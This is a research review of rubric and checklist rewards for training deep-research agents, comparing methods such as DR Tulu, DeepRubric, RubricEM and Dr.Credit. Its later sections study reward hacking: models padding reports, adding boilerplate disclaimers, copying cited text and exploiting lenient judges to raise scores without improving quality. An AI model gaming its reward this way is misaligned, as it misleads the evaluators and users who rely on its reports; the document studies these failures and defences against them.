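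This pattern has two likely causes. The experiment used only questions about scientific literature, which is the subject of ScholarQA. The citation reward also seems to have been active throughout, since Shao and colleagues normally switched it off only after step 650 in these experiments. Citations make up half of the ScholarQA score, so that score could rise a lot even with a poor checklist.

The experiment still supports writing checklists with search results. The model trained with search-based checklists scored 3.1 points higher on HealthBench and 1.7 points higher on DeepResearch Bench than the model trained with checklists written without search, and these differences can't come from the citation part of ScholarQA. However, searching mainly prevented losses on these benchmarks. Five hundred steps may also be too few to judge any of the three checklist versions, since the full run made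 most of its gains on these benchmarks after step 1,000.

### Does it help to change the checklist?

To test the evolving items, Shao and colleagues trained two agents for 2,500 steps, one with these items and one with only the permanent search-based items. The average score across ScholarQA, HealthBench and DeepResearch Bench was up to 2 points lower without the evolving items, and the gap widened during training. A third agent received random rewards, because earlier work had found that Qwen models can improve even from meaningless rewards. Both checklist agents did better than it, so their gains weren't just an effect of more training.

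The two-point difference is modest. When Shao and colleagues retested the finished DR Tulu with the same tools, its HealthBench score rose from 52.8 to 54.0 and its ScholarQA score fell from 88.3 to 87.2, although the four-benchmark average hardly changed. The difference is probably larger than this variation between tests, but they report no repeated training runs.

Guan and colleagues repeated their training with three random seeds and found almost no benefit from changing the checklist alone. Their models wrote medical, scientific and creative answers without searching. A separate model, the same size as the one being trained, wrote the evolving checklist items.

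| Model size | Fixed checklist | Evolving checklist |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 52.90 | 53.19 |
| 14 billion parameters | 59.05 | 59.07 |

The quality of the item writer made more difference. When GPT-4.1 wrote the evolving items, as in DR Tulu, the 8-billion-parameter model's HealthBench score rose from 39.53 to 42.25. With a fixed checklist written by experts, it reached 41.83. The highest score, 45.13, came from training the model to write its own items, with rewards for items that were valid, distinguished between responses and agreed with other sets of items.

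*SERPO* reports a much larger effect. Removing the changes to its checklist lowered the HealthBench score by 12 to 13%, and responses grew to 2.29 times the length of the starting model's. But training the model that wrote or applied the items also lowered the score by about that much, whereas Guan and colleagues found the opposite for the writer. These methods differ too much to give a general estimate. Changing the checklist seems to help when the new items are good, and a fixed checklist from a capable writer may give much of the same benefit.

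### What the citation test shows

Shao and colleagues argue that the rubric reward, rather than the citation reward, produced most of DR Tulu's gains. From step 650, they trained one copy of the agent with the citation reward and another without it. At step 1,300, the average score was 60.6 with the citation reward and 61.2 without it, and the ScholarQA scores were nearly identical.

This shows that the agent could do without the citation reward for the next 650 steps, but not what the reward contributed before step 650, when the agent may have learned most of what it needed about citing sources. In the main run, Shao and colleagues switched the reward off at step 650 because it had stopped improving results and slowed down training. They switched it back on at step 3,350 because citation quality had dropped, so the agent apparently needed the reward from time to time to maintain the skill.

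### Higher rewards without higher benchmark scores

The training reward was a poor guide for choosing between agents. Shao and colleagues also started reinforcement learning directly from Qwen3-8B, without supervised training. That agent reached a higher training reward and used many more tool calls than the supervised one, but scored far lower on the benchmarks. Within a single run, the reward and the benchmark scores usually rose together.

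Part of this gap may come from the reward itself. Each run produces its own evolving items, so a score of 0.7 in one run isn't equivalent to 0.7 in another. Shao and colleagues also suggest that when all of a weak model's reports are poor, the judge may choose between them based on irrelevant features.

Another of their explanations is that the agent learned to write reports that GPT-4.1-mini scores highly, while most of the benchmarks use other judges. This can't be the full explanation, because ResearchQA also uses GPT-4.1-mini as its judge, and its score still fell in all three runs with fixed checklists. A difference between the training and test checklists is a more likely cause of that drop.

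The checklists used to train DR Tulu may be too similar to those used to grade reports on ScholarQA. *AstaBench* (2025), the collection of tests that includes ScholarQA, describes how a judge model sorts the "ingredients" of a good answer into "answer critical" and "valuable". The instructions for DR Tulu's permanent checklist items use the same three terms, and researchers at the Allen Institute for AI worked on both projects. The test questions are different, but training could still teach the agent to write reports that score well on this style of checklist, whether or not readers prefer them.

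Hwang and colleagues had experts rank three reports on the same question, then split each ranking into pairs and compared these with the ScholarQA scores. The score agreed with an expert on 51.6% of the pairs, and two experts agreed on 55.0%. Ties counted as a separate outcome, so guessing would do worse than 50%. The score therefore predicts an expert's preference almost as well as another expert does, but neither predicts it well.

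HealthBench gives better evidence that DR Tulu's gains come from more than a shared style. Physicians wrote its checklists, its judge is GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4.1-mini, and citations aren't a separate part of its score. The agent still gained 14.7 points there, although some of its training questions were also medical and came with ready-made checklists.

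## Building checklists from evidence and crediting the searches behind a report

Rubric rewards like DR Tulu's have two problems. A language model writes the checklist after seeing the question, so the checklist may include items that no source supports or omit important ones. The report also gets only one score after perhaps a dozen searches, and every search receives that same score, whether it found the key study or nothing.

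### Starting from the evidence

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPRUBRIC*, collect evidence on a topic first and then write a question and a checklist to fit it. Their method, DeepRubric, works as follows:

1. A program picks a topic from Wikipedia or from OpenScholar, a collection of scientific papers. It turns the topic into a broad question and retrieves documents.
2. A language model splits the question into narrower ones. The program retrieves documents for each, the model selects those that help answer it, and questions without support drop out.
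3. This continues for up to three levels and produces a tree of about 55 questions. The most specific questions, at the ends of the branches, are its leaves.
4. The model works back up from the leaves. It writes one research question that covers the material worth keeping, and turns the selected leaves into checklist items.
5. A second model checks that the documents support the items and that the question actually asks for them. It then keeps, revises or drops the pair.

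For the heatwave request, one leaf might be the question of whether deaths fell after a particular city introduced a warning system. The matching checklist item would require the report to state that result, and the supporting study would be attached to the item. About 58% of items are factual ones like this. The rest are logical items, which require comparison or synthesis and have no documents attached. A checklist has seven items on average.

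The method produced 9,064 pairs of questions and checklists from 9,838 trees. An 8-billion-parameter model learned to imitate recorded searches for 200 of the questions, then trained on the rest with 140 steps of reinforcement learning. Its average score on ScholarQA, ResearchQA and DeepResearch Bench was 60.8 after imitation and 68.3 after reinforcement learning. DR Tulu, built on the same base model, had reached 68.2 after 1,900 steps and about 13 times as many GPU-hours.

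That comparison somewhat overstates DeepRubric's advantage. Its agent searched a local collection during training, which is faster than searching the web, and the ratio is 6.8 when counting attempts instead of hours. More training on the same questions did not improve DeepRubric's agent, but doubling the number of questions raised its average to 69.4.

A more controlled test kept the questions fixed and changed only the checklists. Each agent had 75 training steps.

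| Checklist | Average score |
|---|---|
| From the tree, revised by GPT-5.1 | 67.1 |
| From the tree, revised by DeepSeek-V3.2 | 67.0 |
| From the tree, not revised | 65.6 |
| From the question alone | 64.8 |
| From the question and search results | 63.3 |

Without revision, the tree scores only 0.8 points higher than a checklist written from the question alone. Revision adds another 1.5. Search results made the checklists worse here but helped in DR Tulu's experiments. The questions came from the trees, which may have put the other checklists at a disadvantage.

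Zhu and colleagues also tested the checklists directly. They copied 750 of their agent's reports and changed three to five facts, such as names and dates, in each copy. The original scored higher than the altered copy 93.9% of the time with tree-based checklists, compared with 86.8% with checklists written from the question and search results. This is better evidence for the tree than the training scores are. However, the agent had trained on tree-based checklists, so its reports may have contained more of the facts that such checklists cover.

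### What an evidence tree leaves out

A tree contains only questions that the model wrote and could answer from the collection. Suppose a report objects that milder summers explain why deaths fell after the warning system began. If no retrieved document makes this point, it can't become a factual item. A logical item about weighing the evidence might cover it, but only if the model wrote one. The tree also omits any relevant study that the retriever missed.

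Because of these gaps, training can discourage good work. Suppose a checklist has seven equally weighted items. Four reports satisfy all seven, and a fifth satisfies six and uses the remaining space for the objection about milder summers. On the checklist score alone, the fifth report gets an advantage of $-2$ and the others get $+0.5$ each, even if the objection is the most useful part of any of the five reports.

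DR Tulu's evolving items could reward the objection once a report had made it, if the item writer recognised its value. DeepRubric's checklists stay fixed during training. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their two collections may not support specialised fields, such as law and medicine, or fast-changing subjects.

### Reference reports and human preferences

QUEST's checklists can more easily credit an unexpected argument. To build them, Xie and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 start from trending search terms, browse the web and arrange the requirements it found in a tree. For factual tasks, a program marks each leaf as passed or failed. For reports, the top level is always instruction following, comprehensiveness, readability and insight, and each of these has items specific to the question. An insight item could give credit for the objection about milder summers even if it appears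 in no source.

A judge model compares the agent's report with a reference report, scoring both from 0 to 10 on every item. If $J_a$ and $J_r$ are their weighted totals, the agent's score is

$$\frac{J_a}{J_a + J_r}.$$

If the agent's report totals 0.72 and the reference totals 0.60, the agent's score is 0.55. Any score above 0.5 means the agent's report beat the reference. Training converts this score into a few fixed reward levels, so reports with slightly different scores can receive the same reward.

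QUEST's training used about 8,000 synthetic tasks in three stages. The model first practised summarising search histories and extracting information from web pages, then imitated recorded searches, and finally trained with reinforcement learning. QUEST's lead over Tongyi DeepResearch on reports reflects all three stages, not just the checklists.

Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, instead trained a model to write checklists that agree with people's choices. They collected more than 5,000 questions with two reports each. At least three of sixteen experts compared each pair, and the majority decided which report was preferred. For each question, the model writes a checklist, and a judge model scores both reports with it. The reward is $+1$ if the preferred report scores higher and $-1$ otherwise. A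 judge's rating of the checklist itself adds to this reward, and an invalid format subtracts 1.

On held-out pairs, these checklists predicted the preferred report more reliably than general checklists or those from an untrained model or one trained by imitation. Using them as rewards also improved DeepResearch Bench scores for both a single agent and a workflow with several roles.

People can prefer a report because of an objection that no checklist anticipated, so this method can teach the model to account for such objections. But Lv and colleagues removed reports with evident factual errors before the experts saw them. This made the comparisons harder and more informative, though few choices can have depended on an obvious error. Training therefore gave the model little reward for writing checklist items that catch obvious errors, which an agent in training will still make.

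### Scoring stages and single actions

A better checklist still produces one score for the whole trajectory. Li, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *RubricEM*, divide each trajectory into planning, research, review and answer. In the review, the agent checks its evidence and plans the report before writing. A judge scores each stage from 0 to 1 with its own evolving checklist, and each stage also gets credit for the later ones. For research, the return is

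$$G_{\text{research}} = R_{\text{research}} + 0.4\,R_{\text{review}} + 0.8\,R_{\text{answer}}.$$

Suppose two attempts both score 0.5 for review and 0.8 for the answer, but one scores 0.9 for research and the other 0.3. Their research returns are 1.74 and 1.14, so training favours the better research even though the reports score the same. GRPO compares these returns across attempts separately for each stage and gives every word within a stage the same advantage.

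RubricEM also reuses lessons from earlier attempts. After an attempt, the same model writes several short reflections on it, such as advice to look for death rates that account for temperature. A judge scores the reflections, and these scores help train the model. The best reflection is saved, and the agent sees it when it gets the same question or a related one.

In 600-step training runs from the same starting model, adding either stage scores or reflections worked better than rewarding only the answer, and adding both worked best. The agents had no stored reflections when tested, so the training itself must have improved the agents.

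RubricEM's full run used about 4,900 questions and 1,400 steps, and raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average score on four report benchmarks from 49.2 to 55.5. DR Tulu started from 46.0 and reached 53.6 after 1,900 steps. RubricEM's lead therefore shrank from 3.2 points to 1.9 during reinforcement learning, and much of the lead comes from a better starting model and different search tools.

A judge that sees a good final answer might give higher scores to the stages that led to it. To test this, Li and colleagues hid the final answers of 265 trajectories and had the judge score the earlier stages again. It gave the same score 89.9% of the time, so the answer had little influence.

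Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCPM-Report*, go further and reward single actions. Their agent drafts a report from a short outline, then repeatedly decides whether to expand a section or stop. The rewards depend on the type of action:

| Action | Main basis of the reward |
|---|---|
| Planning | A judge's ratings of the outline and whether its content is true |
| Searching | Share of the reference documents found |
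| Writing | A judge's ratings, support for claims and overlap with reference citations |
| Stopping | 1 if the decision matches the reference, 0 otherwise |

The references come from a much larger model's trajectories. That model was poor at deciding when to stop, so the researchers made it expand each report up to 12 times and marked the highest-scoring draft as the right stopping point.

The 8-billion-parameter agent scored 46.7 on DeepResearch Bench after imitating about 33,000 actions. Training with rewards for about 5,000 single actions raised the score to 48.8, and 50 steps with a reward for the whole report raised it to 50.1. No run used only the whole-report reward, so it's unclear whether the single-action rewards were necessary. The search reward also has the usual problem of incomplete labels, because a good document gets no reward if the larger model didn't use it.

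### Crediting each page for what it adds

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dr.Credit*, apply the report's checklist to the evidence as the agent finds it. (This is a different Zhu from DeepRubric's.) The credit rule works as follows:

1. When the agent opens a page, a judge compares it with the support already found for each checklist item in that trajectory.
2. For each item, the page earns 0 if it adds nothing, 0.2 for partial new support and 0.5 for strong new evidence. The total can't exceed 1. The program then adds the new support to that item's history.
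3. A search earns the credit of any pages it returned that the agent later opened. It also earns 0.1 for each item supported by the preview of a page the agent didn't open. Its total can't exceed 1 either.
4. The program standardises these credits across all the search and reading turns in the group and adds the result to the report's advantage.

If $c_t$ is the credit for turn $t$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the credits, the turn's advantage is

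$$A_t = A_{\text{report}} + \frac{c_t - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

The turn that writes the final report gets only $A_{\text{report}}$.

The experiments trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on 7,149 of DeepRubric's questions and checklists. The model had first been trained to imitate 1,505 recorded trajectories. The baseline used the same starting model, questions and report reward. The table gives averages over four report benchmarks.

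| Credit added to the report score | Average |
|---|---|
| None | 58.2 |
| Opened pages | 59.7 |
| Opened pages and the searches that found them | 60.4 |
| The same, plus previews | 61.7 |
| The same, plus a discounted share for earlier turns | 59.9 |

The added credit needs the histories of what the agent has already found. On three of the benchmarks, removing all the added credit lowered the average by 3.5 points, and keeping the credit but ignoring the histories lowered it by 3.0. Credit for repeated evidence was therefore almost useless, much as in the knowledge-graph experiments by Sun and colleagues. Removing the report's advantage from the search and reading turns lowered the average by 2.3 points, so those turns still need it alongside the credit for evidence.

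The trained agent also needed fewer research turns. With at most eight, its reports scored 67.7, above the baseline's best of 66.4 with twelve. The baseline had gathered slightly more evidence by its twelfth turn, so the trained agent's better reports don't seem to come from more evidence overall.

### One fact found twice

Suppose a heatwave checklist has an item about whether warning systems reduce deaths. The agent's third search leads to a page with a study that answers this, and its seventh leads to another page that repeats the result. The methods treat the two searches differently:

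| Method | Search 3 | Search 7 |
|---|---|---|
| One score for the report, as in DeepRubric and QUEST | The report's advantage | The same |
| RubricEM | The research stage's advantage | The same |
| AgentCPM-Report, single-action training | Credit for any reference documents it finds | Also credit for any reference documents it finds |
| Dr.Credit | 0.5, if the judge counts the study as strong evidence | 0 |

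If the mean credit in the group is 0.2, the standard deviation is 0.2 and the report's advantage is 0.5, Dr.Credit gives search 3 an advantage of 2.0 and search 7 an advantage of $-0.5$. Training therefore discourages search 7, the repeated search, even though the report was good. The preview check leaves a small loophole because it ignores the histories. If the agent doesn't open the second page but the page's preview mentions the result, search 7 earns 0.1.

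Discouraging search 7 makes sense if the second page copies the first. If the second page reports an independent study with the same result, it makes the conclusion more reliable, but the search earns credit only if the judge counts that confirmation as new support.

Dr.Credit also gives no credit for evidence that its checklists leave out. For example, a search earns 0 if it finds temperature records showing that the summers after the warning system began were milder, but no checklist item covers this. A fixed checklist can therefore discourage an agent from looking for the objection as well as from including it in the report.

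## Reports that satisfy the checklist without being better

A checklist with gaps can discourage useful work and reward additions that don't improve the report. Coverage hacking means raising a coverage or rubric score by mentioning more items without making the report more correct or useful. It can succeed when the judge model credits an item that the text doesn't satisfy, or when the judge marks every item correctly but the rubric leaves out something that matters.

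Suppose someone asks how well a city protects people from heatwaves, and the rubric has three equally weighted items. The report should state how much deaths fell after the city introduced heat warnings, name two other measures, and explain how the city reaches people who live alone. Here are two short reports:

- Report A: "The warnings introduced in 2015 have protected many older residents. The city has also opened cooling centres and planted trees. Volunteers telephone people who live alone."
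- Report B: "Deaths in heatwaves fell by 30% after the warnings began in 2015. The city has also opened cooling centres and planted trees. Volunteers telephone people who live alone. The warnings caused the whole of this fall, so every other city should copy them."

Report A gives no figure for deaths, so it satisfies only two of the three items. A lenient judge might accept "protected many older residents" instead and give it full marks, but a more careful judge would not. Report B satisfies all three items but gives no evidence for its last sentence. No item covers unsupported conclusions, so even a perfect judge would give it full marks.

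Small errors by the judge can have a large effect on training. Under GRPO, a single undeserved credit can determine the whole update when the other attempts at a question are tied.

### Undeserved credit under a weak judge

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues studied both failures in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They used ready-made checklists to train a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and science questions without searching. In each subject, one training run used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) marked the same responses on the same checklist items, but its marks were not used in training.

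Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the items that the training judge had newly begun to credit. The exploitation rate is

$$\frac{\text{weight of newly credited items that all three panel models reject}}{\text{weight of all newly credited items}}.$$

If the judge newly credits three items with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and all three panel models reject only the first, the exploitation rate is 50%. An item that only two panel models reject doesn't count, which makes this a cautious measure.

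| Subject | Training judge | Agreement with panel before training (%) | Exploitation rate during training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | 82.9 | Rose from 39 to 65 |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1 | Stayed between 15 and 21 |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | 75.8 | Rose from 63 to 75 |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1 | Stayed between 19 and 28 |

The weak judge agreed with the panel on 83% of medical items before training, yet most of the new credit it gave late in training was undeserved. A judge's accuracy before training is therefore a poor predictor of its accuracy on text optimised to score well. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise of about 25 points in medicine, which suggests the problem isn't limited to small models.

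HealthBench, which uses different checklists and a different judge, provided an outside check. The score of the medical model trained with the weak judge rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. That is a loss of about a fifth of its gain, although Mahmoud and colleagues report a quarter. The model trained with the strong judge reached 31.9% and ended at 31.6%.

GPT-5.4 described the cause of each of the 53,447 undeserved credits, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three types:

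| Type of error | Share (%) | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound item | 36.0 | The item asks for deaths before and after the warnings, and the report gives only the later figure. |
| Treating something implied as stated | 34.6 | The item asks for a fall in deaths, and the report says that the warnings protected residents. |
| Matching the topic or a related idea | 29.4 | The item asks how the city reaches people who live alone, and the report discusses loneliness. |

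The first type was common even though the judge's instructions required every part of an item to be met. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and changed little during training. DR Tulu's permanent items each contain several requirements, so they are prone to the most common kind of error.

The strong judge's exploitation rate is harder to interpret because the panel models were only about as accurate as the judge, so some of the credits they rejected may have been deserved. On a separate set of responses marked by human experts, the judge's macro-F1, an accuracy measure that weights passes and failures equally, was about 80%, and the panel models scored between 79% and 81%.

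### A strong judge with an incomplete rubric

To look for omissions in the rubrics, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model's responses before and after training with the strong judge. The panel models preferred the trained model's response on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's response on 78.4% when they judged without it. The table gives their average ratings without the rubric, on a seven-point scale.

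| Quality | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Rubric items that reward including particular content carried 90.2% of the weight, and items that require accuracy or the absence of a fault carried 8.6%. During training, the share of content items that the model satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of accuracy and fault items it satisfied fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest rise, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was for safety disclaimers, such as advice to see a doctor, which a model can add to almost any medical answer. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

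The instructions for the comparison without a rubric also favoured short answers. Judges were told to rank a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate response, and the scale for factual correctness depended on the number of errors. A longer response can therefore get a lower rating even if the same share of its claims is false. Among responses to the same question, those that satisfied more presence items tended to make more claims and more false claims, but the share of false claims hardly changed. Readers who want a thorough answer might therefore have a weaker preference for the untrained model, though they would also encounter more false statements in the longer responses.

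A stronger judge reduced the loss of quality. In medicine, overall quality fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 points with the weak judge and 0.31 with the strong one. But even in the science run with the strong judge, the trained model won only 37.6% of comparisons made without the rubric.

These experiments are good evidence that rubric scores and overall quality can diverge, but weaker evidence about the cause. Mahmoud and colleagues did not retrain with a different balance of rubric items, so the explanation based on presence items rests on correlations. Each setting had one training run, and models did nearly all the judging. The trained models also had no search tools. A search agent could look up the facts it adds, which might limit false claims, but it could also find much more material to pad a report with.

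### What happens in research reports

There is less direct evidence from deep-research agents. Shao and colleagues give the example of an agent that copies retrieved text word for word to raise its citation precision. The citation judge correctly marks the copied sentences as fully supported, but the citation score doesn't measure whether the report adds anything to its sources.

DR Tulu's citation reward could rise without the report getting better. In the earlier example, a report with three claims, one of them uncited, earned about 0.73. Adding three copied sentences with correct citations raises the average F1 from 0.56 to 0.78 and the reward to $0.6 \times 0.78 + 0.4 \approx 0.87$, even though the uncited claim is still there and the new sentences may have nothing to do with the question. CaRR's limit of 20 cited pages guards against a related form of citation padding.

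*DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tests how well judges rank such reports. It has 331 sets, each with two to four reports on the same question whose lengths are within 10% of each other. The correct ranking comes from the detailed rubrics of the benchmarks that supplied the questions, with checks by people who had or were studying for a PhD. The judges do not see those rubrics.

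When shown two reports together, GPT-4.1 chose the better one 91.9% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 81.9%, compared with 68.1% for the best reward model trained on human preferences. When judges scored each report separately, their accuracy on the same task was 24.8 percentage points lower on average, and DeepSeek-V3 was right only 50.6% of the time. The judges gave many reports a score of 80 or 85, which produced ties. These results are a reason not to use a single overall score as a reward, and they give some support to rewards like QUEST's, which compare each report with a reference.

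Liu and colleagues examined 52 errors by hand. In 33, the judge based its choice on features outside the rubric. In four, it overlooked missing or invented references, and in another four it treated length, structure or formatting as quality. Some judges favored reports with dense tables and figures even when nobody could trace the numbers. Removing web addresses from the reports made little difference, so links alone don't seem to affect the judges' choices much. Because the compared reports had similar lengths, the benchmark probably understates length bias.

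The benchmark can't reveal omissions in its own rubrics. On one question about training small models, one report scored 0.556 on the rubric and the other 0.333, but all three judges in the error analysis preferred the lower-scoring report. The benchmark counts this as an error by the judges, but the same disagreement would arise if the rubric had left out something valuable.

### Measuring more than coverage

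Scoring coverage and quality separately makes this kind of trade-off easier to see. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) evaluates expert reports with 101 fixed rubric items. Some items check whether a required part is present, and others assess how well the report carries it out. A separate program checks claims against sources. The table gives some of the results on a ten-point scale. The scores for request fulfilment and analytical soundness come from the rubric, and the last two columns come from the claim checks.

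| System | Request fulfilment | Analytical soundness | Information integrity | Information sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, reasoning without search | 4.96 | 5.74 | 2.30 | 4.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, deep research | 4.66 | 5.56 | 5.90 | 7.61 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, reasoning without search | 5.08 | 5.70 | 2.27 | 4.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, deep research | 4.51 | 5.31 | 5.96 | 5.66 |

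Deep research greatly improved the evidence behind the reports but slightly lowered their scores for answering the request and for analysis. The average over DEER's seven dimensions rose for both models, so the average alone would not show the decline. Han and colleagues suggest that using many outside sources can make a report's argument less clear. The comparison uses systems that are no longer current and doesn't involve training, but it shows that more evidence doesn't automatically make a report better.

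Detailed rubric items alone barely improved the agreement between DEER's judge models and experts. Across five judge models, the average correlation with expert ratings was 0.63 for a single overall judgment and 0.64 with the detailed items. It rose to 0.73 when the judges also had expert-written guidance for each task. The correlation between two experts' ratings was 0.81. Judge models apparently need guidance on what a good answer to the particular question contains, which a longer general checklist doesn't provide.

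Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *DRBench Pro*, measure only coverage but divide it into breadth and depth. They build a tree of linked facts from Wikipedia. Each main branch is a direction that a report could explore, and each path along a branch is a chain of related facts. On the heatwave question, a report that mentions warnings, cooling centres and trees has breadth. One that follows the warnings through to the telephone service and a study of its effect has depth. Facts further along a chain earn less if the report skips the link before them. The overall score is the geometric mean

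$$S = \sqrt{\text{breadth} \times \text{depth}}.$$

A report with a breadth of 0.6 and a depth of 0.2 scores 0.35, while one with 0.4 for both scores 0.40. A simple average would give both reports 0.40.

In a test with 72 reports, this score had a rank correlation of 0.833 with experts' ratings of overall quality, compared with 0.597 for the plain share of items covered. Breadth and depth scores also differed between ways of searching. Qwen3.8 Max scored 31.1% for breadth and 44.1% for depth with its own web search, but 46.6% and 50.4% when it searched a fixed copy of Wikipedia using the benchmark's research program. The second set-up may have had an advantage, since the facts in the tree also come from Wikipedia.

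As a reward, this measure would give an agent less reason to write a string of unconnected mentions. It would not discourage false statements or copied text, because the score depends only on which facts the report covers.

### Reducing the judge's errors

The most direct defence against undeserved credit is a stronger judge, and Mahmoud and colleagues' results support using one. But a larger or newer model isn't always a better judge. In their tests on medical items, Qwen3-30B-A3B agreed with the panel only 61.9% of the time and wrongly credited 37.1% of all items. GPT-OSS-20B, which is smaller than the strong judge, agreed with it 90.4% of the time. Developers can run a comparison like this as a first check before training.

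Stricter marking may also help. The judge in DRBench Pro can mark an item as partly satisfied, but the final score gives no credit for this. The judge's macro-F1 against human labels was 0.893 with two levels, compared with 0.806 with three, partly because two levels are easier to match. A strict rule also makes ties more common, which DR Tulu's half marks help to avoid.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes individual judging errors harder to exploit consistently by leaving out a random part of each checklist at every training step. All attempts at a question are scored on the same remaining items, so their scores stay comparable. A phrase that wrongly earns credit on one item does so only at steps that include that item. If a checklist repeats the same requirement in three items, dropping each independently with a probability of 0.5 removes all three only 12.5% of the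 time. A variant therefore drops similar items together, which improved results further.

The training judge was GPT-4o-mini, and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored responses on separate benchmarks every 20 steps. On HealthBench-Hard, the stronger judge's score for an 8-billion-parameter model peaked around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising. The table gives the stronger judge's scores in percent.

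| Benchmark | Items dropped | Peak | Average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard | None | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| HealthBench-Hard | About half | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| ResearchQA | None | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| ResearchQA | About half | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. On ResearchQA, the model trained with every rubric item peaked 10 points above the dropout model's late-training average, so stopping its training there would have helped more than dropout did. Dropping half the items gave the smallest model no gain on HealthBench-Hard. Dropout also can't make up for something missing from the rubric, because it only removes items.

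Yang and colleagues also tried giving more weight to the items that best separate the attempts in a group, but this scored below ordinary training. DR Tulu uses a similar principle to decide which evolving items to keep, though it also writes new ones, so the result isn't a direct test of its method. A large difference between two attempts on an item may come from the judge misgrading one of them.

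### Repairing the rubric

Negative items can penalise faults that the positive items ignore. For example, an item against unsupported conclusions would lower Report B's score. Evolving rubrics can add such items during training. But someone has to anticipate or notice the fault, and a vague item may have no effect, as seems to have happened with Gunjal and colleagues' pitfalls. Mahmoud and colleagues propose targeted negative items but did not test them. They also evaluated their medical model on HealthBench, where accuracy and the absence of faults make up 22.5% of the rubric weight. The model's overall quality fell less there, by 0.24 points, but the same trained model was answering different questions, so the result doesn't show that training with such rubrics would help.

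Developers can also look for omissions before training starts. In RubricArmor, which Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, introduced, models attack and repair a checklist in turn:

1. An attacker writes a response that is meant to satisfy every item but contains a serious fault.
2. The usual judge marks it. If it gets full marks, a separate judge decides whether the fault is real and serious.
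3. A repair model revises the checklist. The program keeps the revision only if the faulty response now loses marks and a reviewer finds the other valid items intact.
4. The process continues for up to seven rounds, or until three rounds in a row bring no accepted change.

One initial checklist checked only whether a response named Paris as the capital of France. A response that placed Paris in Asia got full marks, but the revised checklist caught the error. An attack can also succeed when a vague item lets the judge accept a wrong explanation, so the revisions address some judge errors as well as missing items.

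On nine sets of paired responses, the revised checklists identified the better response 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the original checklists and 74.0% for the best alternative method. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible faults, and to 72.8% when it wrote responses without deliberate faults, so it matters that the attacker writes a concrete bad response. The number of items hardly grew, so the improvement came from better items.

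Yang and colleagues then trained three models with these checklists and got the best result on 13 of 15 combinations of model and measure, though many of the margins were small. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the strongest rival won slightly more comparisons than RubricArmor (40.0% against 39.6%), but RubricArmor led after a correction for length (33.6% against 31.9%). This is indirect evidence that RubricArmor discourages padding. The training requests came from ordinary chat, and research reports are harder to judge because, if the attacker cites an invented study, the second judge may not recognise the fault without searching for the study.

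### Limiting length and checking claims

A length limit is a simple way to reduce padding, and a penalty for long answers greatly improved RioRAG's fact recall. The limit has to be tight enough that the model must choose which items to include. Mahmoud and colleagues capped responses at 2,000 tokens, and their medical model's answers still nearly tripled in length. A limit also doesn't prevent false or unsupported claims in a short report. Report B could keep its last sentence unless it was already at the limit.

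Checking claims against sources addresses that omission more directly. DEER's program splits a report into claims and links any claim without a citation to an earlier sentence that has one. If Report B cited a source for the fall in deaths, the program could test whether that source also supports the claim that the warnings caused all of it. The chosen version of the claim check had an F1 score of about 87% against expert labels.

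The check can't assess a claim that has no source anywhere in the report, so a reward would have to penalise such claims separately. It also passes copied sentences and true sentences that don't help the reader. Cost is another obstacle. A full DEER evaluation, including the rubric, costs about \$0.50 to \$1 per report, so scoring eight attempts at each of DR Tulu's roughly 9,000 questions once would cost \$36,000 to \$72,000.

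### Knowing when to stop

If a reward becomes misleading only after some training, developers can limit the damage by stopping in time. The right moment is hard to find because the training score may keep rising. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) presents CHERRL, an environment in which that moment is known. CHERRL adds a bonus to an ordinary judge's score whenever a response contains a chosen feature, such as particular words or self-praise. Hacking begins when the bonus is clearly inflating the score and the feature has become common among high-scoring responses.

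A 4-billion-parameter model trained in eight settings began reward hacking in six of them, as early as step 68 and as late as step 478. On an instruction-following task, it began to exploit a bonus for certain words at step 116, one for a particular format at step 301 and one for self-praise at step 478. Hacking began sooner when the rewarded feature already tended to occur in successful responses. A model might therefore quickly learn to exploit a judge's bias toward long or heavily cited reports, because good reports often have both features.

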